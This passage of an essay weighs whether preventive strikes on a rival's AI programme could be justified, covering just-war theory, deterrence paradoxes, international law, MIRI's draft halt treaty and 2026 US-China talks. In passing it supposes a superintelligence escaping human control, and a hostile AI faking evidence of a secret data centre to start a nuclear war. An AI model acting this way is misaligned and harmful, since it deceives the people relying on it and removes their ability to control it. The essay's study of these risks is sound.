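Luban makes an exception for serious threats from "rogue states", by which he means militaristic states with an ideology that favours violence and a record of using it. Shue (2005) thought this exception largely defended the Bush administration's policy of striking first. But in the Russian edition of his article, Luban (2016) excludes threats to a country's hopes of a higher standard of living, and threats whose seriousness doesn't come from the target's deliberate acts.

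These exclusions would rule out many attacks on AI programmes. A state could not attack a rival just because AI was making the rival richer. It might also be barred from attacking a rival whose AI could escape control, because the rival would not intend the disaster. A supporter of the attack could reply that the rival is still building the AI deliberately.

### Supreme emergency and imposed risk

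Walzer himself allowed an exception to the protection of civilians, which he called *supreme emergency*. In 1940 and 1941, Britain faced a Nazi victory and had almost no way to hurt Germany except by bombing its cities. Walzer believed killing German civilians violated their rights, but that British leaders could do it to avert a danger that was both imminent and unusually horrifying. He thought this justification expired once the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war, so it didn't cover the bombing of Dresden in 1945.

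*Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) names Robert Nozick, Thomas Nagel and Richard Brandt as other philosophers who believe in firm moral rules but accept similar exceptions. McMahan, in *Pacifism and Moral Theory*, describes a constraint under which killing an innocent person is permissible only if necessary to prevent a vastly worse outcome.

Human extinction is horrifying enough to count as a supreme emergency in Walzer's sense, but it is harder to show that it is imminent. German bombers were already over London in 1940, whereas a rival a year from AGI may never build a superintelligence, or may build one that works as intended. Supporters of an attack can answer that the last chance to stop a superintelligence may come long before it does any harm. But Britain was also already at war, and Walzer's exception, which loosens the rules for fighting a war, doesn't obviously permit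 starting one.

The supreme emergency exception supports the rivalry argument less. Walzer thought Japan's conquests in the Second World War were more ordinary aggression than Germany's, and that they created no supreme emergency for the United States. A government that feared only losing influence to a rival with AGI could not appeal to the exception. It would need good reason to expect something like massacre or enslavement.

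An attack may be justifiable without making an exception to the rule against preventive attack, on the grounds that the rival is already doing wrong by exposing everyone on Earth to a risk of death without their consent. If a man builds a bomb in a block of flats to see how it works, his neighbours may stop him by force, even if he wishes them no harm and the bomb has only a 5% chance of going off.

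McMahan's account of liability gives this view some support. In one version of the paralysis example, the enemy has decided to kill you but has made no plans. McMahan thinks that killing him could still be just, because he is responsible for putting you at much greater risk and forcing you to choose between his life and yours. Farrell defends a similar principle in *Justification of Deterrent Violence*. If someone knowingly and wrongfully forces you to choose who will suffer harm, you may choose that person.

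Because of the word "knowingly", Farrell's principle doesn't clearly cover developers who sincerely believe their AI is safe, although a government that understood the danger and carried on would come closer. The man with the bomb is also the only person his neighbours need to hurt, whereas an attack on a nuclear power could kill millions of people who had put nobody at risk. Defenders of such an attack would therefore still need the argument from catastrophe.

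McMahan's best real example is Israel's destruction of the Osirak reactor. Iraq was officially still at war with Israel, a state newspaper had said the reactor was intended for use against "the Zionist enemy", and the reactor would soon be too dangerous to bomb. McMahan thinks there is a very strong case that the attack was legitimate, partly because he believes it killed nobody. According to most accounts, it killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Later evidence that Iraq's nuclear efforts had been hesitant before the attack also weakens his case.

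A broken promise could make an attack easier to justify. McMahan argues that if Iraq had possessed banned weapons in 2003, its violation of the 1991 ceasefire might have made it liable to preventive action. Breaking an AI treaty could have a similar effect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would presume that anyone who exceeded its training limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence. This argument would not apply to a state that had never signed the treaty.

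### Whether the rival could use the same argument

Anyone who defends a preventive attack has to accept other states using the same justification. McMahan notes that the Bush administration gave three main reasons for treating Iraq as a threat: it had weapons of mass destruction, a recent history of aggressive war and a habit of making threats. All three were also true of the United States, but nobody in the administration thought this gave Iraq a right to attack.

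The rivalry argument has the same problem. American officials could say that China is developing a dangerous technology and has designs on Taiwan. Chinese officials could reply that the United States is further ahead, has attacked Iran twice in two years, and has a president who says that whoever wins AI wins. By that standard, the American programme is the more urgent target. Patell and Guest wrote their paper for American policymakers because they were worried about this kind of attack.

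The argument from imposed risk can be applied consistently, but only if it also applies to the attacker's own programme. If American and Chinese superintelligences would each have a 20% chance of killing everyone, then if one programme is a legitimate target, so is the other. Brazil or Nigeria, which would bear the risk without building anything, would have a stronger complaint against both countries than either has against the other. An American government could use the argument consistently only if it had halted its own programme, or had sincerely offered to if China did the same. It would also have to accept that other states could legitimately strike American data centres if the United States was the one that refused to stop.

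Luban objects that states are not moral equals in the way that people are, and McMahan finds this convincing. On this view, a careful democracy might have rights that a reckless dictatorship lacks. But most countries' citizens believe that the threats they face are unjust and the threats they pose are not, so McMahan expects governments to misapply any such rule regularly. A claim to be the more careful builder would be more persuasive if outsiders could check it.

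### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

A government might believe that attacking would be wrong and still want to threaten an attack, hoping it would never have to carry it out. During the Cold War, philosophers debated whether such threats are permissible. As Dworkin explains in *Nuclear Intentions*, Anthony Kenny and others argued that if using nuclear weapons is impermissible, so is threatening to use them. They relied on what Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to intend to do something you know to be wrong.

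Kavka argued that this principle fails in what he called *special deterrent situations*, which meet four conditions:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust act, a defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people if it happens. A bluff probably wouldn't work.
2. The intention would very likely prevent the act.
3. The threatened harm is very large, but not much larger than the harm it would prevent.
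4. If the act happened anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

Kavka imagines a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. Retaliating would be wrong because it would kill millions of innocent people for little benefit. But forming the intention would probably save millions of lives, with only a small risk that the country would have to act on it. Kavka concludes that forming the intention is right. Intentions normally matter because of the acts they lead to, but this one matters because it deters the enemy, and if it succeeds, the country never retaliates.

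This leads to a second paradox. Rational, morally good leaders can't form the intention, because they know they would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate when the time came. To make the threat sincere, they would have to become worse people or give control to somebody who would enjoy revenge. Kavka also mentions machines programmed to retaliate automatically, like the "dead hand" systems that Goldstein and Salib fear.

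Walzer also reluctantly defended nuclear deterrence as a response to a permanent supreme emergency. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan opposed nuclear deterrence but rejected the argument that it is wrong because it involves wrongful intentions. In *Devil's Bargains*, the philosopher David Lewis sided with Kavka but warned that not all deterrence involves the paradox.

A threat to strike a data centre may avoid the paradox of nuclear deterrence, in which it can seem right to threaten retaliation that would be wrong to carry out. Nuclear retaliation comes too late to save the victims, but a strike on an AI project could still prevent the disaster. If the strike would be justified, threatening it is not paradoxical.

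If the strike would be wrong, Kavka's defence works only when the threat is very likely to succeed. Suppose the government will carry out its threat if the rival refuses to stop, and that a strike has a 20% chance of leading to nuclear war. The threat then creates a 1% risk of nuclear war if its chance of success is 95%, and a 10% risk if its chance of success is 50%.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the chance of success would be far lower, and called Yudkowsky's proposal in TIME nuclear brinkmanship. The critic imagined Xi Jinping giving the United States six months to ban AI research or face airstrikes on Silicon Valley, and put the chance that the United States would comply below 1%. Giving in would invite more ultimatums, so the United States would probably speed up its research and hide its data centres. A hostile AI might also start a nuclear war by faking evidence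 of a secret data centre.

The critic also objected on moral grounds that, under Yudkowsky's plan, if Uganda built an AI to find a cure for a disease, countries that had no treaty with it could order it to stop and then bomb it. The critic added that if most governments feared AI enough to risk nuclear war, they could instead use sanctions, cut off the supply of chips or spend vast sums on alignment research. The critic accepted that the plan might make sense for someone who thought doom was almost certain.

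Others replied that Yudkowsky was only describing how to enforce a treaty. In the forum thread *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, one participant objected that attacking countries outside a treaty isn't enforcing it. Another asked whether a country that had never joined the Biological Weapons Convention could flagrantly ignore it without risking military action. It probably couldn't, but the risk that other states would attack doesn't give them a right to do so.

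Yudkowsky doesn't defend his threat in Kavka's way. He wanted people who propose laws and treaties to be honest about the force behind them, and in replies that a LessWrong user collected in *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*, he wrote that threatening force without having to use it "is not very morally distinct" from using it. He therefore has to show that the strike itself would be justified, and he believes it would be.

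### What international law permits

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against another state's territory or political independence, with two main exceptions. Article 51 allows a state to defend itself or an ally "if an armed attack occurs", and the Security Council may authorise force to deal with a threat to peace.

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 51 allows a state to strike first when an attack is imminent. Those who think it does often cite the *Caroline* case. In December 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that had been supplying rebels in Canada. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later said that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

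The attack in the opening case would fail this test because the rival is a year away from AGI, the attacker has plenty of time to deliberate, and building an AI is not an armed attack. *Predictive Defense Systems and Pre-Emptive Strikes under International Law*, by the law firm ARROWS, describes preventive strikes on distant threats as generally illegal. McMahan says that the illegality of preventive war is uncontroversial. The Security Council unanimously condemned the Osirak attack in 1981 as a violation of the Charter.

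Governments can try to stretch the meaning of "imminent". In 2002 the Bush administration said it had to adapt the idea to terrorists and rogue states, and claimed a right to act "preemptively" even if the time and place of an attack were uncertain. McMahan, following the legal scholar Kimberly Ferzan, objects that this abandons imminence altogether. Defining "imminent" to mean that a state is about to lose its last chance to act also abandons it, because a state could then attack any rival that was about to move its weapons underground.

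The draft treaty on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence. Under the draft's *Article XII*, a state could sabotage or destroy AI hardware in any country as a last resort, whether or not that country had joined the treaty. The members would agree not to treat such attacks as aggression. But a treaty can't take away the rights of a state that hasn't joined it, and duties under the UN Charter override those under any other treaty.

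The Security Council could avoid this problem by declaring an AI programme a threat to peace and authorising force against it. *What's Wrong With Preventive War?* (Kaufman, 2005) argues that neither those who defended preventive war after the invasion of Iraq nor those who thought only self-defence could justify war were quite right. The Council's power to act before an attack is one reason to agree. But Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto its decisions. The Council might authorise an attack on a North Korean data centre, but China or the United States would veto an attack on its own.

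The law is even less permissive of threats than Kavka is. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that if using force would be unlawful, a declared readiness to use it is an unlawful threat. The judges split seven to seven on nuclear weapons, and the president's casting vote decided the result, according to the UN's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*. The court held that threatening or using such weapons would generally be unlawful, but could not say whether this was true in extreme cases of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. A state that feared conquest by a rival with AGI might appeal to this uncertainty, but it would still have to show that it was acting in self-defence.

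International law regulates the AI programme itself much less than an attack on it. Lubin (2025) argues in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* that existing rules largely ignore how states prepare for war in peacetime, including how they develop military AI. Building a dangerous AI may therefore break no rule about the use of force, whereas bombing the state that builds it would give that state a legal right to defend itself.

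A government determined to attack might ignore all of this. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* accuses the Trump administration of no longer even pretending to follow the law in its 2026 war against Iran. Earlier American governments at least tried to present their uses of force as legal.

### State enforcement and private violence

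Some people have argued that if AI threatens everyone's life, private citizens are justified in attacking the companies that build it. Yudkowsky (2026) rejected this in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He argued that good laws make force predictable and avoidable because people can learn and obey them, whereas people can't protect themselves from every stranger who might decide to attack them.

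Yudkowsky also argues that private violence wouldn't work. If someone forced one company to close, its researchers would find jobs elsewhere and other companies would buy its chips. Stopping 5% of AI research would only delay everyone's deaths slightly. A ban has to cover the whole world, which only governments can achieve.

Some commenters on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* worried that this second argument seems to leave open whether terrorism would be acceptable if it worked. Yudkowsky had denied this elsewhere, and others replied that trying to murder Altman was simply evil. Another commenter agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but doubted that only states can provide it, since Parliament fought Charles I in the name of rules he was breaking, and some governments use force unpredictably.

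Yudkowsky applies his distinction to a hypothetical case in which North Korea has stolen chips and built a secret data centre. As in his earlier Russian example, the United States and China would give a clear warning before they struck. He doubts that North Korea would respond with its nuclear weapons, of which it may have about 50. He has apologised for a remark in which he imagined the United States and China agreeing to use nuclear weapons to enforce a ban.

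By Yudkowsky's own standards, a surprise American attack on a Chinese data centre would have much in common with private violence. No rule that both countries followed would have let China predict the attack, or avoid it by obeying the rule. The attack would also fail his practical test if work continued at every other data centre, including the American ones.

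## Agreement, reassurance and delay as alternatives

A rule that both countries followed would require an agreement, and people who favour an attack usually assume the rival would never accept one. The failed talks in the opening case are weak evidence for this assumption, because a rival that refused to stop alone might still accept a halt that bound both sides and that each could verify.

States have accepted large sacrifices of this kind before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the main naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads each. But the naval limits collapsed after Japan withdrew in the 1930s, and warships are easier to count than AI models.

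### When both governments fear losing control

A shared danger of misalignment eases the commitment problem, because a rising state has less to gain by breaking its promises later.

Suppose a halt that both states can verify is worth 0.5 to each of them. Building a superintelligence while the other side holds back is worth 1 if the builder keeps control and 0 if it doesn't. If the chance of losing control is m, breaking the agreement is worth 1 − m. When m is 0.1, breaking it is worth 0.9, which is more than the halt's 0.5, so a promise to stop is hard to believe. A government would keep its promise out of self-interest if m were 0.7, because breaking it would be worth only 0.3.

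A halt would also stop the shift in power that makes preventive war tempting. Inspections would still be necessary, because neither government can see what the other believes. A government that suspects its rival secretly thinks the risk is low has a reason to keep a hidden programme.

Researchers at MIRI argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to make governments stop. In this example, that chance is enough only if a government values a halt at more than 0.9. A government that hoped to use AI to overtake its rival might not value it that highly.

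### If only one government is afraid

The case for attack usually involves a rival that isn't worried. Suppose the government in the opening case puts m at 0.7, while its rival, a year from AGI, puts it at 0.1. The rival expects a value of 0.9 from finishing and 0.5 from halting, so it refuses to stop.

The worried government could offer the rival concessions in return for a halt. If it values life under the rival's aligned AI at 0.2, letting the rival finish is worth only 0.06 to it (a 30% chance of 0.2), while a halt is worth 0.5. It would therefore gain from any deal in which it gave up less than 0.44. The rival would want at least 0.4, so a deal is just possible if the rival gains as much from the concessions as the government loses by making them. But the government would have to give up most of the value of the halt.

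The concessions would also have to last as long as the halt, because a rival that received everything at once could then start building again. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, similarly thinks that rewards in general work best when they are ongoing but depend on good behaviour.

Bargaining like this gives each government a reason to sound less afraid than it is, since the less worried side gets better terms. It also gives the worried government a strong reason to share its evidence. If safety research persuaded the rival to raise its estimate of m from 0.1 to 0.4, the concession the rival would require would fall from 0.4 to 0.1.

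Penalties could help once the rival had signed. Suppose a state caught running a secret project would end up with only 0.3. A rival that still put m at 0.1 would then keep to the halt if inspectors had more than a two-thirds chance of catching it.

If evidence, concessions and penalties all failed, only force could stop this rival. Failed talks alone don't establish that force is the only option.

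### A draft treaty to halt development

The MIRI researchers published their draft treaty in November 2025 to show what a verified halt might involve. They want it to cover the whole world. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

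Under the draft, nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. People could keep using existing models.

Governments would have 120 days to move every large group of AI chips to declared sites, where inspectors could monitor their use. An undeclared group could have no more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

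Better algorithms could undermine these limits. The draft cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, the 16 chips could do in about nine days what had once taken two years. The draft therefore also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence, though its authors admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. Governments would look for violations through intelligence work, interviews with researchers, and whistleblowers, who could claim asylum abroad.

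An Executive Council would run the coalition by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. That might make the treaty acceptable to both, but either country could block a special inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory, because such inspections need the council's approval. The other would then have to rely on its spies and on routine monitoring of declared sites.

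Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that traditional arms control suits AI. Civilian and military AI are often the same, so inspectors who could tell them apart would also learn military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. This might make AI weapons easier to monitor, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence. MIRI's draft avoids part of the problem because its limits apply to large training runs whatever their purpose, although inspectors would still see sensitive code and data.

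The halt could last for decades. MIRI's researchers accept that it would mean giving up the American lead and many benefits of better AI, and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

### How the treaty would use force

A member would need credible evidence of a prohibited project before using the force that Article XII of the draft allows. The table compares this use of force with a surprise attack by one state on a rival's programme.

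| | Surprise unilateral strike | Force under Article XII |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The attacker's own judgement | Rules that members accepted in advance, with a review by the council after the attack |
| Warning | None | Published limits, and normally sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council first |
| Equal treatment | The attacker can continue its own programme | The same training limits for every member |
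| Room for error | Depends on the attacker's spies | Inspections before an attack, and public conditions for ending it |

The difference in authority is smaller than it looks, because a member would not need anybody's permission to attack. Since the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding that its own attack was unjustified, while smaller members could not. Article XII also lets members skip the gentler measures in an emergency, and a government that wanted to attack would probably claim there was one.

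Inspections would make a bigger difference. In the earlier example with fairly good spies, false alarms in 10% of harmless years meant only about one alarm in three was real. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 1%, more than four in five would be real. But if the treaty also deterred most violations, cutting the chance of a real attempt from 5% a year to 1%, only about half the alarms would be real. Members would therefore need to stay cautious about using force even if the treaty worked well.

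The treaty would not remove the risk of nuclear war. If China or the United States broke it, the other would again have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power. Gathering chips at known sites would also make them easier to destroy. MIRI's researchers consider this an advantage, because the prospect of a successful strike should discourage cheating, but a government might refuse to sign because its chips would be vulnerable.

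A state leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, but it might refuse. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued to develop nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

Still, a treaty that kept force as a last resort would probably be less dangerous than attacking now. If any strike has a 20% chance of causing nuclear war, and the treaty leads to a strike in one case out of ten, the overall risk is 2%. Removing Article XII might not reduce that risk much, since a frightened government could attack anyway.

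### Promising not to dominate a rival

A halt would deal with the danger of extinction. A government that mainly fears conquest might accept less than a halt if it believed that the first state to build AGI would leave it alone. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, February 2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise this.

Ordinary assurances prove little, because a government planning to dominate its rivals would give them too. Political scientists therefore look for *costly signals*, actions that reveal a government's intentions or change its incentives because they require it to give something up.

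A promise not to seek domination is more reassuring if breaking it carries a penalty. Public commitments create one, because a government that breaks its word damages its reputation. If Washington instead spent $100 billion on a gesture of goodwill, the spending would not show that its intentions were peaceful, because a government planning domination would be at least as willing to pay. Such a government would have even more to gain by avoiding an attack while it was still vulnerable.

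In Patell and Guest's basic model, such a promise is credible only if the penalty at least equals what an aggressive government would gain from domination. If the government would gain 100 from domination and lose 20 from a ruined reputation, the promise isn't credible.

A large shift in power makes the problem worse. A state that no longer needed other countries would care less about its reputation with them. Financial penalties would also deter it less. A deposit worth 10% of today's American economy would be worth only 1% of an economy that AGI had made ten times larger. Intentions can also change. A president who sincerely promises restraint may become more ambitious once domination is possible, or may have a successor who doesn't want restraint.

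Patell and Guest also consider ways to remove the option of domination, such as building AI systems that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. But nobody can yet make an AI refuse reliably, and a rival would have to verify that there were no secret systems without this limit. Even a system that always refused might invent ordinary technologies that its owner could use for conquest, or help to build a successor without the limit.

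Other possibilities are more speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy them if the United States attacked another state. It could also build weapons that could fire only after an enemy attack, or data centres that shut down automatically if sensors detected an American first strike, though each side would then have a reason to try to fool the sensors. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to such measures today.

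Congress could take a more ordinary step by demanding a say before any first strike, but the wording would matter. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An attack by AI-controlled weapons might fall outside that definition because it could involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

Reassurance doesn't have to be complete to prevent a war. In the earlier example of preventive war, attacking was a government's better choice only if it was more than about 83% sure that power would shift against it. Suppose Chinese leaders fear that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States would get one, and that it would then threaten China's survival. If they are 95% sure of each step, they are about 86% sure of all three, so they attack. If American reassurance lowers their confidence in the last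 step to 90%, the combined figure falls to about 81% and they wait. The reassurance may also need to last only until China expects to catch up.

Mueller warns that a country's reputation changes slowly and that foreign governments will believe its actions over its words. Racing hard for AGI may therefore make American promises less convincing. He advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential, although AI companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate it and a louder voice than the government.

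Restraint alone does nothing to prevent misalignment. A government could intend to keep every promise to its rivals and still lose control of its AI.

### Making an attack pointless

A state could also try to make sure it would survive whatever its rival built or attempted. Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM that he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also improve its intelligence about AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and protect its infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks.

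Mazarr considers resilience the most important part. He argues that the Cold War stayed cold because neither side could strike first without facing retaliation, and that MAIM reverses this by making first strikes routine. He wants each country to be able to absorb an attack and retaliate, so that neither could gain from striking first.

The strategy depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects, which would give both sides time to adapt to each new danger. If a state moved from AGI to superintelligence in a few months, better-protected power stations might not help its rival much. Beijing could also see Mazarr's call for continued investment as racing, even if Washington only wanted to keep pace.

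Frelinger and Mueller make a related proposal in their AGI Rideout strategy, published in April 2026. Besides a more resilient AI industry, they want the United States to develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many options as possible open for American leaders, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

Most resilience measures don't threaten anybody, and one country can adopt them without waiting for the other. But they can be expensive, and Mueller expects private companies to resist sacrificing efficiency for them.

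Resilience also conflicts with the draft treaty. A government that follows Mazarr's advice hides, spreads out and defends its AI infrastructure, while a government that joins MIRI's coalition gathers its chips at known sites where others could disable them. Resilience makes sense if the main danger is a war over AI, but it could make a superintelligence that escapes control harder to stop, because the data centres would be protected from attack.

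### Talks and proposals in late 2026

The United States and China had begun to talk about AI by December 2026 but had not agreed to limit it. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

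The White House statement on the agreement, in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese version refers to AI. "Super intelligence" here is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Neither version commits either country to limiting training, admitting inspectors or stopping any project.

After the Trump-Xi summit, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer confirmed that there were "no specific new AI developments", as Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced that the dialogue had begun.

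MIRI's researchers include similar steps in a possible route to their treaty. The two presidents would first make a joint declaration on responsible AI, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential systems. Later they would set up secure communication channels and notify each other before large training runs. The September agreement provides for one secure channel but none of the other steps.

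The leaders also seem to differ about the danger. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Trump's repeated dismissal of fears that AI could threaten humanity with Xi's statement that AI must develop under human control. If these statements reflect what they believe, China might be more willing to discuss limits. But Xi's remark doesn't show that he would accept a halt. In the Chinese account of the talks, quoted in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), he spoke of jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI, which is a different problem from an AI that nobody controls.

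Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to a statement from his office. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. So far this is only a proposal and binds no country. Burnham has indicated that he wants international principles before a dedicated British law.

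In an open letter, employees of AI companies asked governments to "pace" the development of the most advanced AI. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* discusses the letter and suggests setting thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to become severely dangerous, and giving companies incentives to respond if they cross one. Neither the letter nor the post is binding on companies.

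Anthropic has slowed down slightly on its own. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its smaller-scale research continues, and the delay doesn't bind any other company. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

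On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that his company was willing to collaborate but that developers could easily game this measure. The proposal doesn't yet commit OpenAI, its American competitors or any Chinese laboratory to stop at a particular level.
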